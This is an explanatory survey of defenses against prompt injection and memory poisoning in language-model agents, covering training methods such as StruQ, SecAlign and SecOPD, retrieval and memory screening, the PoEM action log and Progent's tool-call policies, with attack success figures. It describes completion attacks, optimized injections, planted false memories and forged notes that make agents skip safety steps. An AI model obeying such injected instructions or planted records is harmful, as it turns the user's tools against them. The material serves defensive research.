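*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) aims to give language models an equivalent of the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a program called the front end joins them, using reserved tokens in the model's vocabulary as delimiters to mark where the instruction, the data and the response begin. The front end deletes any text in the data that would become a reserved token, repeating until none remains, because removing one delimiter can join the pieces of another.

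The deletion is meant to stop completion attacks, in which the attacker writes a fake answer to the user's request, then a delimiter and a new instruction, so that the first task seems to be over. When the attacker used the real delimiters, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on an undefended Llama-7B.

The delimiters have no effect on the model's behavior until it learns what they mean. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on the Alpaca dataset. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another example to the data, and in the last quarter they added one in the form of a completion attack. Examples without a data part stayed as they were. The target y_w is always the answer to the real instruction, and for an input x the training minimizes

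−log p(y_w | x)

The tests used 208 texts, each with an injection telling the model to print a certain word. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on the trained models, but attacks optimized for each text did much better:

| Attack | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Completion attack with the real delimiters | 96% → 0% | 96% → 0% |
| Tree-of-Attacks, in which a language model revises the text | 97% → 9% | 100% → 36% |
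| GCG | 97% → 58% | 99% → 56% |

The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Of the texts that Tree-of-Attacks generated against the trained models, 68% were closely related to the user's request, much like VeriGrey's injections. The instructions in the training data came from random examples and were usually unrelated to the request, which may be why the models were less prepared for related ones.

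### SecAlign and the preference loss

StruQ trains the model only on right answers. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can produce V^L different answers of length L, so raising the probability of the right one can still leave the attacker's answer likely, whereas in a classifier with two outputs it would lower the other's probability by the same amount. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on both the right answer and the one the attacker wants.

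In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function that performs the task in the data. The data contains the task, determining whether a number is prime, followed by an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer y_w is the function, and the rejected answer y_l is that dinosaurs are extinct. The injected question and its answer come from another example in the dataset, so nobody has to write or rate anything by hand.

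The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. It minimizes

L = −log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before training. σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the function becomes more probable relative to the answer about dinosaurs, compared with their probabilities under the frozen copy.

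The following log-probabilities are invented. Before training, the model strongly prefers the injected question. The margin m is the expression inside σ, and the size of each correction to the model is proportional to 1 − σ(m).

| Stage | log π_θ, function | log π_θ, dinosaurs | Margin m | Loss | 1 − σ(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −10 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Midway | −15 | −20 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
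| Late | −15 | −40 | 3.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the margin is 0.1 × [(−15 + 20) − (−40 + 10)] = 3.5. By then the corrections are about a seventeenth of their original strength, and training on this pair has almost stopped.

In the experiments on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the rejected answers fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign. The success rates of the strongest optimized attack on two other models fell accordingly:

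| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

In these tests, the model was again asked to print one word, and the injection came at the end of the text, where all the injections in the training data had been. On a more varied set of tasks, one type of handwritten attack succeeded 6.5% of the time when placed at the end of the text and 11.0% of the time when placed at the beginning.

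### Meta-SecAlign on agent benchmarks

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found a worse side effect of training on injections that always come last. The model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last rather than to distrust the data. In AgentDojo, the user's request follows several instructions in the system prompt, so the model treated the request as an injection and often returned nothing.

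The researchers, from Meta and Berkeley, made two changes to the training data. They put 45% of the injections at the beginning of the data and 45% at the end, with completion attacks making up the rest. They also replaced the dataset's answers, which an old OpenAI model had written, with answers from the model they were about to train. That model produced y_w by answering the real request without the injection, and y_l by answering the injected request on its own. Because the answers were its own, training didn't also push it towards another model's style. With both changes, the agent completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks. Without either change, it completed 15.5%.

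Meta released the weights of two trained models, Meta-SecAlign-8B and Meta-SecAlign-70B, under licenses that permit commercial use. The table gives results for the larger one. WASP is a benchmark for web agents, with 37 legitimate tasks and 84 attacks.

| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | With SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, utility without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, utility under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
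| AgentDojo, ASR | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent, ASR | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| WASP, utility without attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP, agent starts on the attacker's task | 20.2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| WASP, agent completes the attacker's task | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo doesn't show that it resists attacks, since the agent hardly did anything. The AgentDojo and InjecAgent figures also reflect a second defense, which repeats the user's request. Without that repetition, Meta-SecAlign lowered the ASR from 23.0% to 2.3% on AgentDojo and from 86.0% to 2.1% on InjecAgent.

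AgentDojo utility rose only for Llama 3.3 70B. Before the training, this model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls. It did so less often afterward, and the researchers don't know why. On three other models, utility fell by one or two of the 97 user tasks, which is a better estimate of the training's effect on utility. The drop on WASP is a single task.

All these attacks were fixed texts. When the researchers used GCG against the 70B model on simple text tasks, the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1% before the training. Other teams have since broken models trained this way, for instance with the white-box attacks in *May I have your Attention?* (2025).

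### SecOPD and feedback on each token

A hijacked model often does what both the user and the attacker want. When asked to explain biodiversity, it may give a good explanation and then add the attacker's sentence. DPO compares whole answers, so it can't mark the explanation as right and the last sentence as wrong. *SecOPD* (2026), by Yibo Peng, Long Lian, Wagner and Sizhe Chen, all at Berkeley, instead gives the model feedback on every token.

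Their method is on-policy distillation, in which a model (the student) writes its own answers and a second model (the teacher) scores them.

1. The student receives a request and data containing an injection, and writes an answer z₁, z₂ and so on.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the same request and data without the injection. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens, given the ones before.
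3. The training makes tokens with a high score more likely and those with a low score less likely. The score is

Aₜ = log π_teacher(zₜ | clean input, z₁ … zₜ₋₁) − log π_θ(zₜ | attacked input, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

Suppose the student gives a word in the explanation a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The score is log(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.18. If the student then starts the attacker's sentence with a word that it gives a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives 0.001, the score is −6.7. The teacher can be an undefended model because its input never includes the injection.

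On the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, Peng and colleagues compared SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives each answer a single score. For the adaptive attack, PISmith, they trained a separate attacking model against each defense and gave it ten attempts on each of 1,024 text tasks.

| Training | Fixed attacks, text tasks | PISmith, text tasks | AgentDojo ASR, fixed attack | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo utility under attack |
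|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% | 74.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% | 79.8% |

SecOPD's large advantage over Meta-SecAlign is on text tasks. On AgentDojo, their attack success rates differ by only about eight of 949 pairs, and SecOPD completed far fewer user tasks under attack than Meta-SecAlign did. In the Slack suite, SecOPD completed 50.5% of user tasks under attack, compared with 72.4% for the undefended model, and the attack still succeeded 24.8% of the time. Peng and colleagues didn't run PISmith on agents, so the 9.0% doesn't show how an agent using this model would do against an adaptive attacker.

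The Meta-SecAlign paper reported an attack success rate of only 2.2% for the same model on AgentDojo. One likely reason for the difference is that its tests ran with the model's reasoning off, while Peng and colleagues left it on for AgentDojo.

### SecPO and a better reference model

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) traces part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to its DPO loss. DPO discourages the model from moving far from the frozen copy, which keeps it from losing other abilities. But when the input contains an injection, the frozen copy follows the injected instruction, so it is a poor model to stay close to. SecPO instead computes the copy's probabilities for both answers on the clean input, replacing π_ref(y | x) with π_ref(y | x without the injection).

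In the prime-number example, suppose the frozen copy's log-probabilities without the injection are −12 for the function and −60 for the unrequested remark about dinosaurs. In the late stage, the margin is then 0.1 × [(−15 + 12) − (−40 + 60)] = −2.3 instead of 3.5. The value of 1 − σ(m) is 0.91 instead of 0.03, so training keeps making large updates where DPO would almost have stopped. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average log-probability of rejected answers fell to about −400 with DPO and −700 with SecPO.

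The researchers also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, a language model tried up to 240 candidate injections, and the model in training learned from the most effective one. They tested the resulting model, again based on Qwen3.6-27B, on AgentDojo against an attacker who could make 800 attempts per task. At least one attempt succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The researchers report no noticeable loss of utility on nine benchmarks.

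### What the training leaves open

Training lowers the probability that a model follows an injection, but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore any particular one. Even a small probability matters if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who made 800 attempts would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Chen and colleagues wrote in the SecAlign paper that their method can't achieve complete security, and they recommended combining it with other defenses. Shi and colleagues tried one such combination, Meta-SecAlign with Progent.

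A model may also learn to reject only injections that clearly depart from the user's task. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B with injections designed to produce an almost correct answer, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. At least one of three attempts succeeded in 36.7% of cases, compared with 3.2% for ordinary injections.

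All five methods also need the software to label which text is untrusted. They therefore can't help an email assistant decide whether to follow a to-do list, and the SecPO paper explicitly excludes such cases from its scope. With stored memories, the software may label untrusted text as trusted. Hermes Agent, for example, puts its saved notes into the system prompt, which these models treat as trusted, so a planted instruction there would get no special scrutiny.

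False records that contain no instruction, which filters can miss, are also a problem for this kind of training. In every attacked training example, the preferred answer ignores an instruction in the data and relies on the rest. The training therefore doesn't teach a model to doubt false statements, and a model that ignores every instruction in its data could still act on a false record.

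## Defenses for poisoned memory and retrieval

A false record that contains no instruction can get past both filters and specially trained models. Researchers have therefore also tried to keep such records out of the memory, make an agent less likely to retrieve them, or limit what it does after reading them. There is still little work specifically on these defenses, and according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), most of it concerns attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA.

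### Perplexity filtering and rephrasing

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison against two simple defenses. Both act on the query and leave the stored records alone.

A perplexity filter rejects queries that a language model predicts poorly. Perplexity is the exponential of AgentPoison's coherence loss. It is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, and 100 if the probability is 0.01. A trigger made of unrelated fragments raises a query's perplexity, so the filter can reject the query.

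The rephrasing defense uses a language model to rewrite the whole query before the agent searches its memory. The rewrite should keep the query's meaning, but if it drops the trigger's words, the query's embedding may move back towards the genuine records.

The table shows end-to-end success rates. The undefended rates come from the main results for GPT-3.5 with the contrastive embedder. Chen and colleagues used the same combination to test the four losses.

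| Attack | Agent | No defense | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Agent-Driver | 56.8% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| AgentPoison | StrategyQA | 58.6% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| BadChain | Agent-Driver | 44.0% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| BadChain | StrategyQA | 52.9% | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| GCG | Agent-Driver | 37.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| GCG | StrategyQA | 38.4% | 24.0% | 28.0% |

Both defenses worked well against GCG's garbled triggers, but AgentPoison lost less than ten points on Agent-Driver and gained a little on StrategyQA. With rephrasing, retrieval success on StrategyQA rose from 65.5% to 94.4%, much like the unexplained rise in the tests with damaged triggers. It is hard to see how either defense could help an attacker, so the set-up had probably changed, and the StrategyQA figures are weak evidence that the defenses don't work there.

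Rephrasing worked much better as a defense on EHRAgent, a result that appears only in the paper's appendix. It lowered the attack's retrieval success from 98.9% to 34.0% and its end-to-end success from 58.3% to 17.0%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary queries. EHRAgent's trigger is two unconnected words, which a model may easily drop when it rewrites the whole query. When the researchers paraphrased only the trigger, retrieval success stayed at 85.1%. Their claim that AgentPoison withstands both defenses therefore doesn't hold for EHRAgent.

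### Answering from each passage separately

David Wagner, Chong Xiang and four other researchers developed RobustRAG, which they describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, all retrieved passages go into the same input, so one malicious passage can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

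A majority vote is a simple way to combine the answers from retrieved passages. In an invented example, an agent retrieves five passages to find out when a bridge opened. The genuine passages all give 1932, and the planted ones all give 1952.

| Planted passages | Votes for 1932 | Votes for 1952 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1932 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1932 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1952 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1952 |

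When five retrieved passages each get one vote, a single planted passage loses four to one. An attacker who plants all five wins unopposed, and three are enough for a majority. In practice, fewer than three may be enough, because some genuine passages don't contain the answer. RobustRAG combines answers with two methods that are more elaborate than this vote and also work for longer free-form text.

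RobustRAG's developers can prove, for some questions, that an attacker who controls a limited number of passages cannot spoil the answer. On the question set RealtimeQA, this guarantee covered 38% of questions. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Against actual poisoning and injection attacks, it lowered the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

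Chen and colleagues argue that RobustRAG can hardly stop AgentPoison, because the attack ensures that every retrieved record is a planted one, leaving no genuine answers to outvote the false ones. But they report no test of this claim, and in their own results the agent retrieved at least one genuine record in about a fifth of cases on Agent-Driver and a third on StrategyQA.

The number of planted records matters too. Chen and colleagues planted only two in EHRAgent's memory, so an agent that retrieved five would always get at least three genuine ones, but an attacker could plant more. RobustRAG also needs a separate model call for each passage, and applying it to an agent's plans would require a way to decide whether two plans agree.

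### Screening what the agent saves

Screening new memories is difficult when an attack resembles ordinary work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* notes that MINJA evades both detectors that read the prompt and methods that clean a memory by examining its embeddings. Sunil and colleagues attribute this to MINJA's plausible reasoning, since a claim that a patient's data has moved to another file could be true.

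The researchers tried two defenses of their own. One gives each input and output a trust score based on keyword checks, a language model's judgment and the safety of the generated code. The other stores a trust score with each memory, lowers it as the memory ages, and ignores memories with low scores. A strict trust threshold rejected every entry, while a lenient one let subtle attacks through.

Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection defenses on their memory-poisoning benchmark. PIGuard is a classifier with 86 million parameters. CommandSans, with 279 million, is designed to remove instructions from text. The other two were DataFilter and PromptArmor, the cleaning filters from Berkeley. PromptArmor used Llama 3.1 70B as its guardrail model. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the four defenses for memory poisoning. The table gives each defense's false-positive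 rate (FPR) and its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks it flags.

| Defense | TPR, original | FPR, original | TPR, adapted | FPR, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 47.67% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | – | – |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 61.00% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 61.60% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor had the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, but it still missed about a third of the attacks. DataFilter flagged clean texts more than twice as often as attacks. The clean texts included material the agent was supposed to remember, which may explain some of the false alarms. After adaptation, CommandSans was much more usable, PIGuard caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms, and PromptArmor did slightly worse. Most of the percentages fit a test of 300 attacks and 300 clean texts,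 so PromptArmor's decline amounts to about 18 attacks.

The defenses did better when the text contained an obvious sign of an attack, such as a command to remember something or a claim repeated several times. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of these obvious attacks, but only 42.50% of attacks that used plausible false facts, invented past successes or poisoned skills. Retraining raised PIGuard's detection rate for the less obvious attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%.

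Dash and colleagues conclude that a defense should act when the agent writes to memory, not only when it reads outside text. They recommend precise rules on what an agent may save, a record of each entry's source, and checks on new entries before the agent uses them. They didn't build or test these measures.

### Telling the model what not to remember

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to make assistants more selective by changing their prompts. They tested four versions:

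- plain instructions not to form memories because of requests in outside content;
- instructions that a program called GEPA had repeatedly revised to resist evasive attacks;
- markers around outside content, with a strict reminder not to form memories from it;
- the plain instructions and the markers together.

The basic attack was the one the researchers had used on undefended assistants. For the adaptive attack, they repeated the template search with access to the defended prompt format. The table shows how often assistants with their own memory tool stored a false memory about the conversation. Each defended cell gives the percentage for the basic attack, then for the adaptive attack.

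| Model | No defense | Plain instructions | GEPA instructions | Markers | Plain instructions and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
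| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Plain instructions stopped the attack on Gemini but did little to stop it on GPT-5.5. With GEPA's instructions, no rate exceeded 6.2% under the basic attack, but the adaptive attack raised Kimi's rate to 64.6%. (For DeepSeek, the paper's text gives 21.8%, but its table gives 25.2%.) Under the same instructions, the adaptive attack raised Kimi's rate for false memories about actions, such as how to handle files, from 2.5% to 37.5%.

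The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the basic one, as with markers on DeepSeek. Its search evidently didn't always find the strongest attack, so even the low rates may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve.

With the plain or GEPA instructions, every model still saved memories when the user asked directly. That test doesn't measure whether the instructions also stop an assistant from saving useful facts it would normally save from a document. The defenses also depend on the assistant deciding what to save, because instructions to the assistant don't control what a separate memory-building program stores.

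Pulipaka and colleagues also tried detecting the attack. The best document scanner, based on the model Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the malicious passage. Another detector, which requires access to the model's internal activations, reached an AUROC above 0.95 after training on as few as 125 documents. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious example higher than a random clean one. The attacks in this study also contained text designed to make the assistant save a memory, which gives a detector more to find than a plain false statement does.

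### Ranking memories by where they came from

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested how much damage plain false statements can do. He used Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's company, and LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hidden in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that repeated a false answer, for instance that the user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. The exchanges reused wording from the question but contained no instructions, and the attacker didn't refine them.

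These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store and lowered the accuracy of the answers from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis screens new memories with fixed rules and, for some, a language model, but it rejected none of the 360. A screening program can't reject the false number of playlists unless it has the true number to compare it with. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model, the same screening caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. The abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, but that rate is for the version without a language model.

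Aegis also labels each memory with the channel it came from, known as its provenance, and prefers memories from trusted channels. Leaving out smaller terms such as age, it ranks a memory m for a query q by

S = w_s · cos(q, m) + w_t · τ(m)

Here τ is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages. An untrusted memory can therefore outrank a trusted one only if its cosine similarity is higher by more than 0.7 · w_t / w_s. With the default weights, w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, that margin is 0.175, but the false memories beat the genuine evidence by 0.32. Karunanidhi then raised the margin to 0.544 by setting w_s to 0.45 and w_t to 0.35.

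The similarities in this example are invented, apart from the gap of 0.32 between the first two rows.

| Memory | Similarity | τ | Score, default weights | Score, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, from the user | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False, from a web page | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| True, from a web page | 1.00 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.450 |

The new weights rank the user's true statement above the false one. But they also rank it above a true statement from a web page, even when that statement matches the query perfectly, and any other user memory with a similarity of 0.50 would rank just as high.

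In the test, the default weights gave 31.7% accuracy, no real improvement on 30.0%. The new weights raised it to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then changed which memories came from untrusted sources. When the untrusted memories included many harmless ones that didn't contain the answers, the new weights raised accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%, partly by removing irrelevant material. When the answers themselves came from untrusted sources and there were no false memories, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, and the agent mostly answered that it didn't know.

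Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of retrieved memories that can come from untrusted sources, without excluding those sources entirely. Nobody has tested this in Aegis yet. The limit would have to be below 20% to have any effect, because three of the 15 memories the agent retrieved per question were false. Even then, it might keep a false memory and exclude a true one, because both have the same label.

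The labels may also be wrong. Karunanidhi cites an argument by Yedidel Louck that an attacker can disguise an untrusted source by getting the agent to summarize it or a trusted tool to repeat it. If the software then labels the summary as the agent's own work, a false statement from that source becomes trusted. Louck proposes attaching the original source to a memory when the agent first writes it, in a form that later processing can't change.

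Karunanidhi's experiment covers one memory system, one embedder and one question-answering model. The attacker knew the questions but didn't adapt to the defense, so a more capable attacker could do more damage. The arithmetic of the weights also applies to other systems that add similarity and trust this way, but the size of the effect depends on how similar their memories are to each other.

### Checking that a remembered action happened

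Ordinary software can check false memories about the agent's own actions. In the FARMA attack, an attacker plants false notes that the agent has already completed a safety step, such as validating the source of a medical record. The agent takes the notes for its own and skips the step. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) presents a defense, PoEM, that checks a separate log and ignores the wording of such notes.

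1. When a safety step runs, the software that executes the agent's actions adds an entry to the log with the action and its subject, such as the source it validated.
2. If the agent later decides to skip that step, PoEM looks for an entry with the same action and subject.
3. If it finds one and the log is intact, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise the software carries out the step.

The attacker can write to the agent's memory but not to the log. Each entry also has a code that makes tampering detectable:

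mᵢ = HMACₖ(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

HMAC is a standard function that computes a code from a text and a secret key k. For each entry, the text joins (‖) the action aᵢ, its subject xᵢ, the step number sᵢ and the previous entry's code mᵢ₋₁. Without the key, an attacker can't compute a valid code for a false entry. Changing an old entry breaks the chain of codes, and PoEM then doesn't let the agent skip anything.

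Rahman and Kim tested PoEM with agents for health records, question answering and shopping. They compared it with SENTINEL, a filter by FARMA's developers that looks for suspicious wording, and with their own versions of three other defenses. The table shows how often reworded forgeries made the agent skip a safety step, and how often the agent could still skip a step it had already completed.

| Defense | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Legitimate skips kept, GPT-4o |
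|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 43% | 67% |
| Rejecting unusual notes | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Requiring signed notes | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Always performing the step | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

SENTINEL stopped every forgery in its original wording, but a language model given SENTINEL's list of suspicious signs got past it on the first attempt. Signatures didn't help because the attacker controlled a plugin with permission to write to memory, so the forged notes had valid signatures. The filter for unusual notes did poorly, but it compared words instead of embeddings, so its result is weak evidence about more advanced detectors, such as the one in *MEMSAD*.

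PoEM blocked all 300 reworded forgeries on each of three models. It also blocked a false log entry, an attempt to use a real entry about a different source, and a note saying that a source was exempt from validation. These results follow from the design, because the software performs the step whenever the log has no matching entry, regardless of what the model has read. The tests therefore show that the program works as intended, but they provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could get around it. Checking a log of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds, roughly 0.1% of the time one model call takes.

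The log records that a step ran, but the published entry format has no field for the result. A failed validation could therefore justify skipping the step later, unless the software logs only successful validations. Entries also never expire, although a source that was safe last month may have changed since. The scheme fails if the attacker obtains the key. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and its models date from 2024.

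PoEM can't check claims about the world, such as the false one MINJA plants about a patient's data. It also covers only decisions the developer has chosen to guard. When a forged note leads the agent to delete a record, PoEM stops the deletion only if the developer has made deletion depend on a logged step, such as the user's confirmation. Progent, which Shi and colleagues also tested against AgentPoison, instead checks the agent's tool calls against a policy.

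## How Progent restricts an agent's tool calls

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules before the tool runs. It blocks any call that no rule allows, whatever led the model to make it. It doesn't check whether the agent has read an injected instruction or retrieved a planted record.

Progent applies least privilege, an old principle of computer security that gives a program only the permissions its task needs. Agents usually have many more. A user may ask an email assistant only for a summary, but the assistant can also send and delete messages, because its developer gave it tools for everything users might request. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can use all of those tools.

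Shi and colleagues published Progent in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026. In the earlier version, a language model could extend the agent's permissions during a task, and the safeguards depended mostly on how the researchers prompted that model. The revision added a logical test that detects any extension, and someone must now approve an extension before Progent applies it.

### The policy language

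A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule has four parts:

- an effect, which is either "allow" or "forbid";
- the name of a tool;
- conditions on the tool's arguments;
- a fallback, which determines what happens when Progent blocks a call.

Leaving out the fallback, a rule for a banking agent might be:

allow send_money when recipient in {Ana, Ben} and amount ≤ 100

Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, check a list's length, or match text against a pattern, such as any address at the user's company. A rule can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

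Conditions on arguments matter because the same tool can be safe with some arguments and dangerous with others. AgentDojo's tool filter switches whole tools on or off, so it must let the agent pay either anyone or nobody. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another system for authorizing tool calls, uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks in which the agent calls a tool that its task requires, but with an argument that the attacker has chosen.

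When Progent blocks a tool call, its fallback can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return a message to the agent. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason for the block, suggests trying something else, and repeats the user's request. The agent can therefore continue with the user's task after Progent blocks an injected step.

Progent stores its rules in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what structured data may contain. Popular model services already format tool calls as JSON, so existing software can check them against the rules. Language models can also write rules in this format.

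Developers and users can write rules by hand for restrictions that should apply to every task. Shi and colleagues advise against treating every read-only tool as safe, since a health record needs more protection than a weather forecast. Tools that send emails or delete files need strict rules because their effects are often irreversible. The earlier version of Progent included one program that checked that each condition suited the argument's type and another that warned when two rules for the same tool could apply to the same call.

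### How Progent checks a call

When an agent calls a tool t with arguments v, Progent looks at the rules for t.

1. If the arguments meet the conditions of any forbid rule, Progent blocks the call.
2. Otherwise, if they meet the conditions of an allow rule, Progent lets the call run.
3. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call.

The set of calls that a policy P allows is therefore

A(P) = { t(v) : v meets at least one allow rule for t and no forbid rule for t }

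Under the banking rule above, A(P) includes a payment of 80 to Ana, but not a payment of 120 to her or a payment of 80 to anyone except Ana and Ben. If the developer also forbids payments over 50, A(P) no longer includes the payment of 80 to Ana, although the allow rule still covers it. Because forbid rules come first, a developer's ban holds whatever allow rules a model adds later. In the earlier version, each rule had a priority number, and forbid rules came first only among rules of equal priority.

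The check does not use a language model. The same call under the same policy always gets the same result, regardless of what an email says.

In the agent loop, Progent replaces oᵢ = E(cᵢ) with oᵢ = E(P(cᵢ)), where P(cᵢ) is the original call if the policy allows it and the fallback if it doesn't. Progent doesn't change the agent's model. Because the check needs only the policy and the call, researchers can also apply it to recorded runs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a competing defense, did this to compare the two systems. Its developers had to write policies by hand for three agents that Progent's published policies didn't cover.

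Developers can install Progent as a library by adding a few lines of code around the agent's tools. Users can instead run it as a proxy, a separate program through which the agent connects to its model and external tools. The proxy requires no changes to the agent, but it can't restrict built-in tools that bypass it.

### How a model writes and updates the policy

Handwritten rules can't anticipate every request, so a language model writes additional rules for each task. Given the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, it lists the tools the task needs and restricts their arguments. It does this before the agent reads any emails or web pages, so text hidden in them can't influence these initial rules.

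Progent assumes the request is benign. If it is malicious, as in RedCode, the model might write a rule that permits the harmful action, and a handwritten forbid rule would be needed to block it.

An agent often finds during a task that it needs more permissions, or that it can work with fewer. Progent therefore checks after each tool call whether to update them.

1. A language model decides whether the call might make an update necessary. It sees the user's request, the available tools and the call, but not the result.
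2. If so, a second prompt gives the model the result and the current rules, and the model proposes a new policy.
3. A program called an SMT solver tests whether the new policy allows any call that the current one doesn't.
4. If it allows no such call, the update is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion, and Progent applies it only with approval.

Progent withholds the result in step 1, so an injection in the result cannot affect the decision whether to update. But the model has to read the result in step 2, and the injection may then cause it to propose a harmful rule.

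In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argued that the earlier version of Progent, which had no solver in the update process, still depended on a language model to ignore malicious instructions. They recommended having a separate model evaluate updates in isolation from the agent's own model. The revision instead uses a solver, whose test gives the correct answer even if an injection has completely misled the model that proposed the update.

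### Five policies for one email task

The policies below are invented, but they are based on the tool calls in Shi and colleagues' email example, including the injected request to forward the inbox. The user's request to carry out an emailed to-do list doesn't mention Slack, so it gives no reason to allow Slack messages in the first policy.

| Policy | When the model proposes it | What it allows | Type of change | Outcome |
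|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Before the agent starts | Searching for an email with the given sender and subject | First policy | In force |
| P2 | After the agent reads the to-do list | The same search, plus looking up the user's Slack account, reading the 20 latest emails and sending a Slack message to anyone | Expansion | The user approves it |
| P3 | After the agent finds the user's Slack name | Reading the 20 latest emails and sending a Slack message to the user | Narrowing | Applied automatically |
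| P4 | After the agent reads the emails | Sending a Slack message to the user | Narrowing | Applied automatically |
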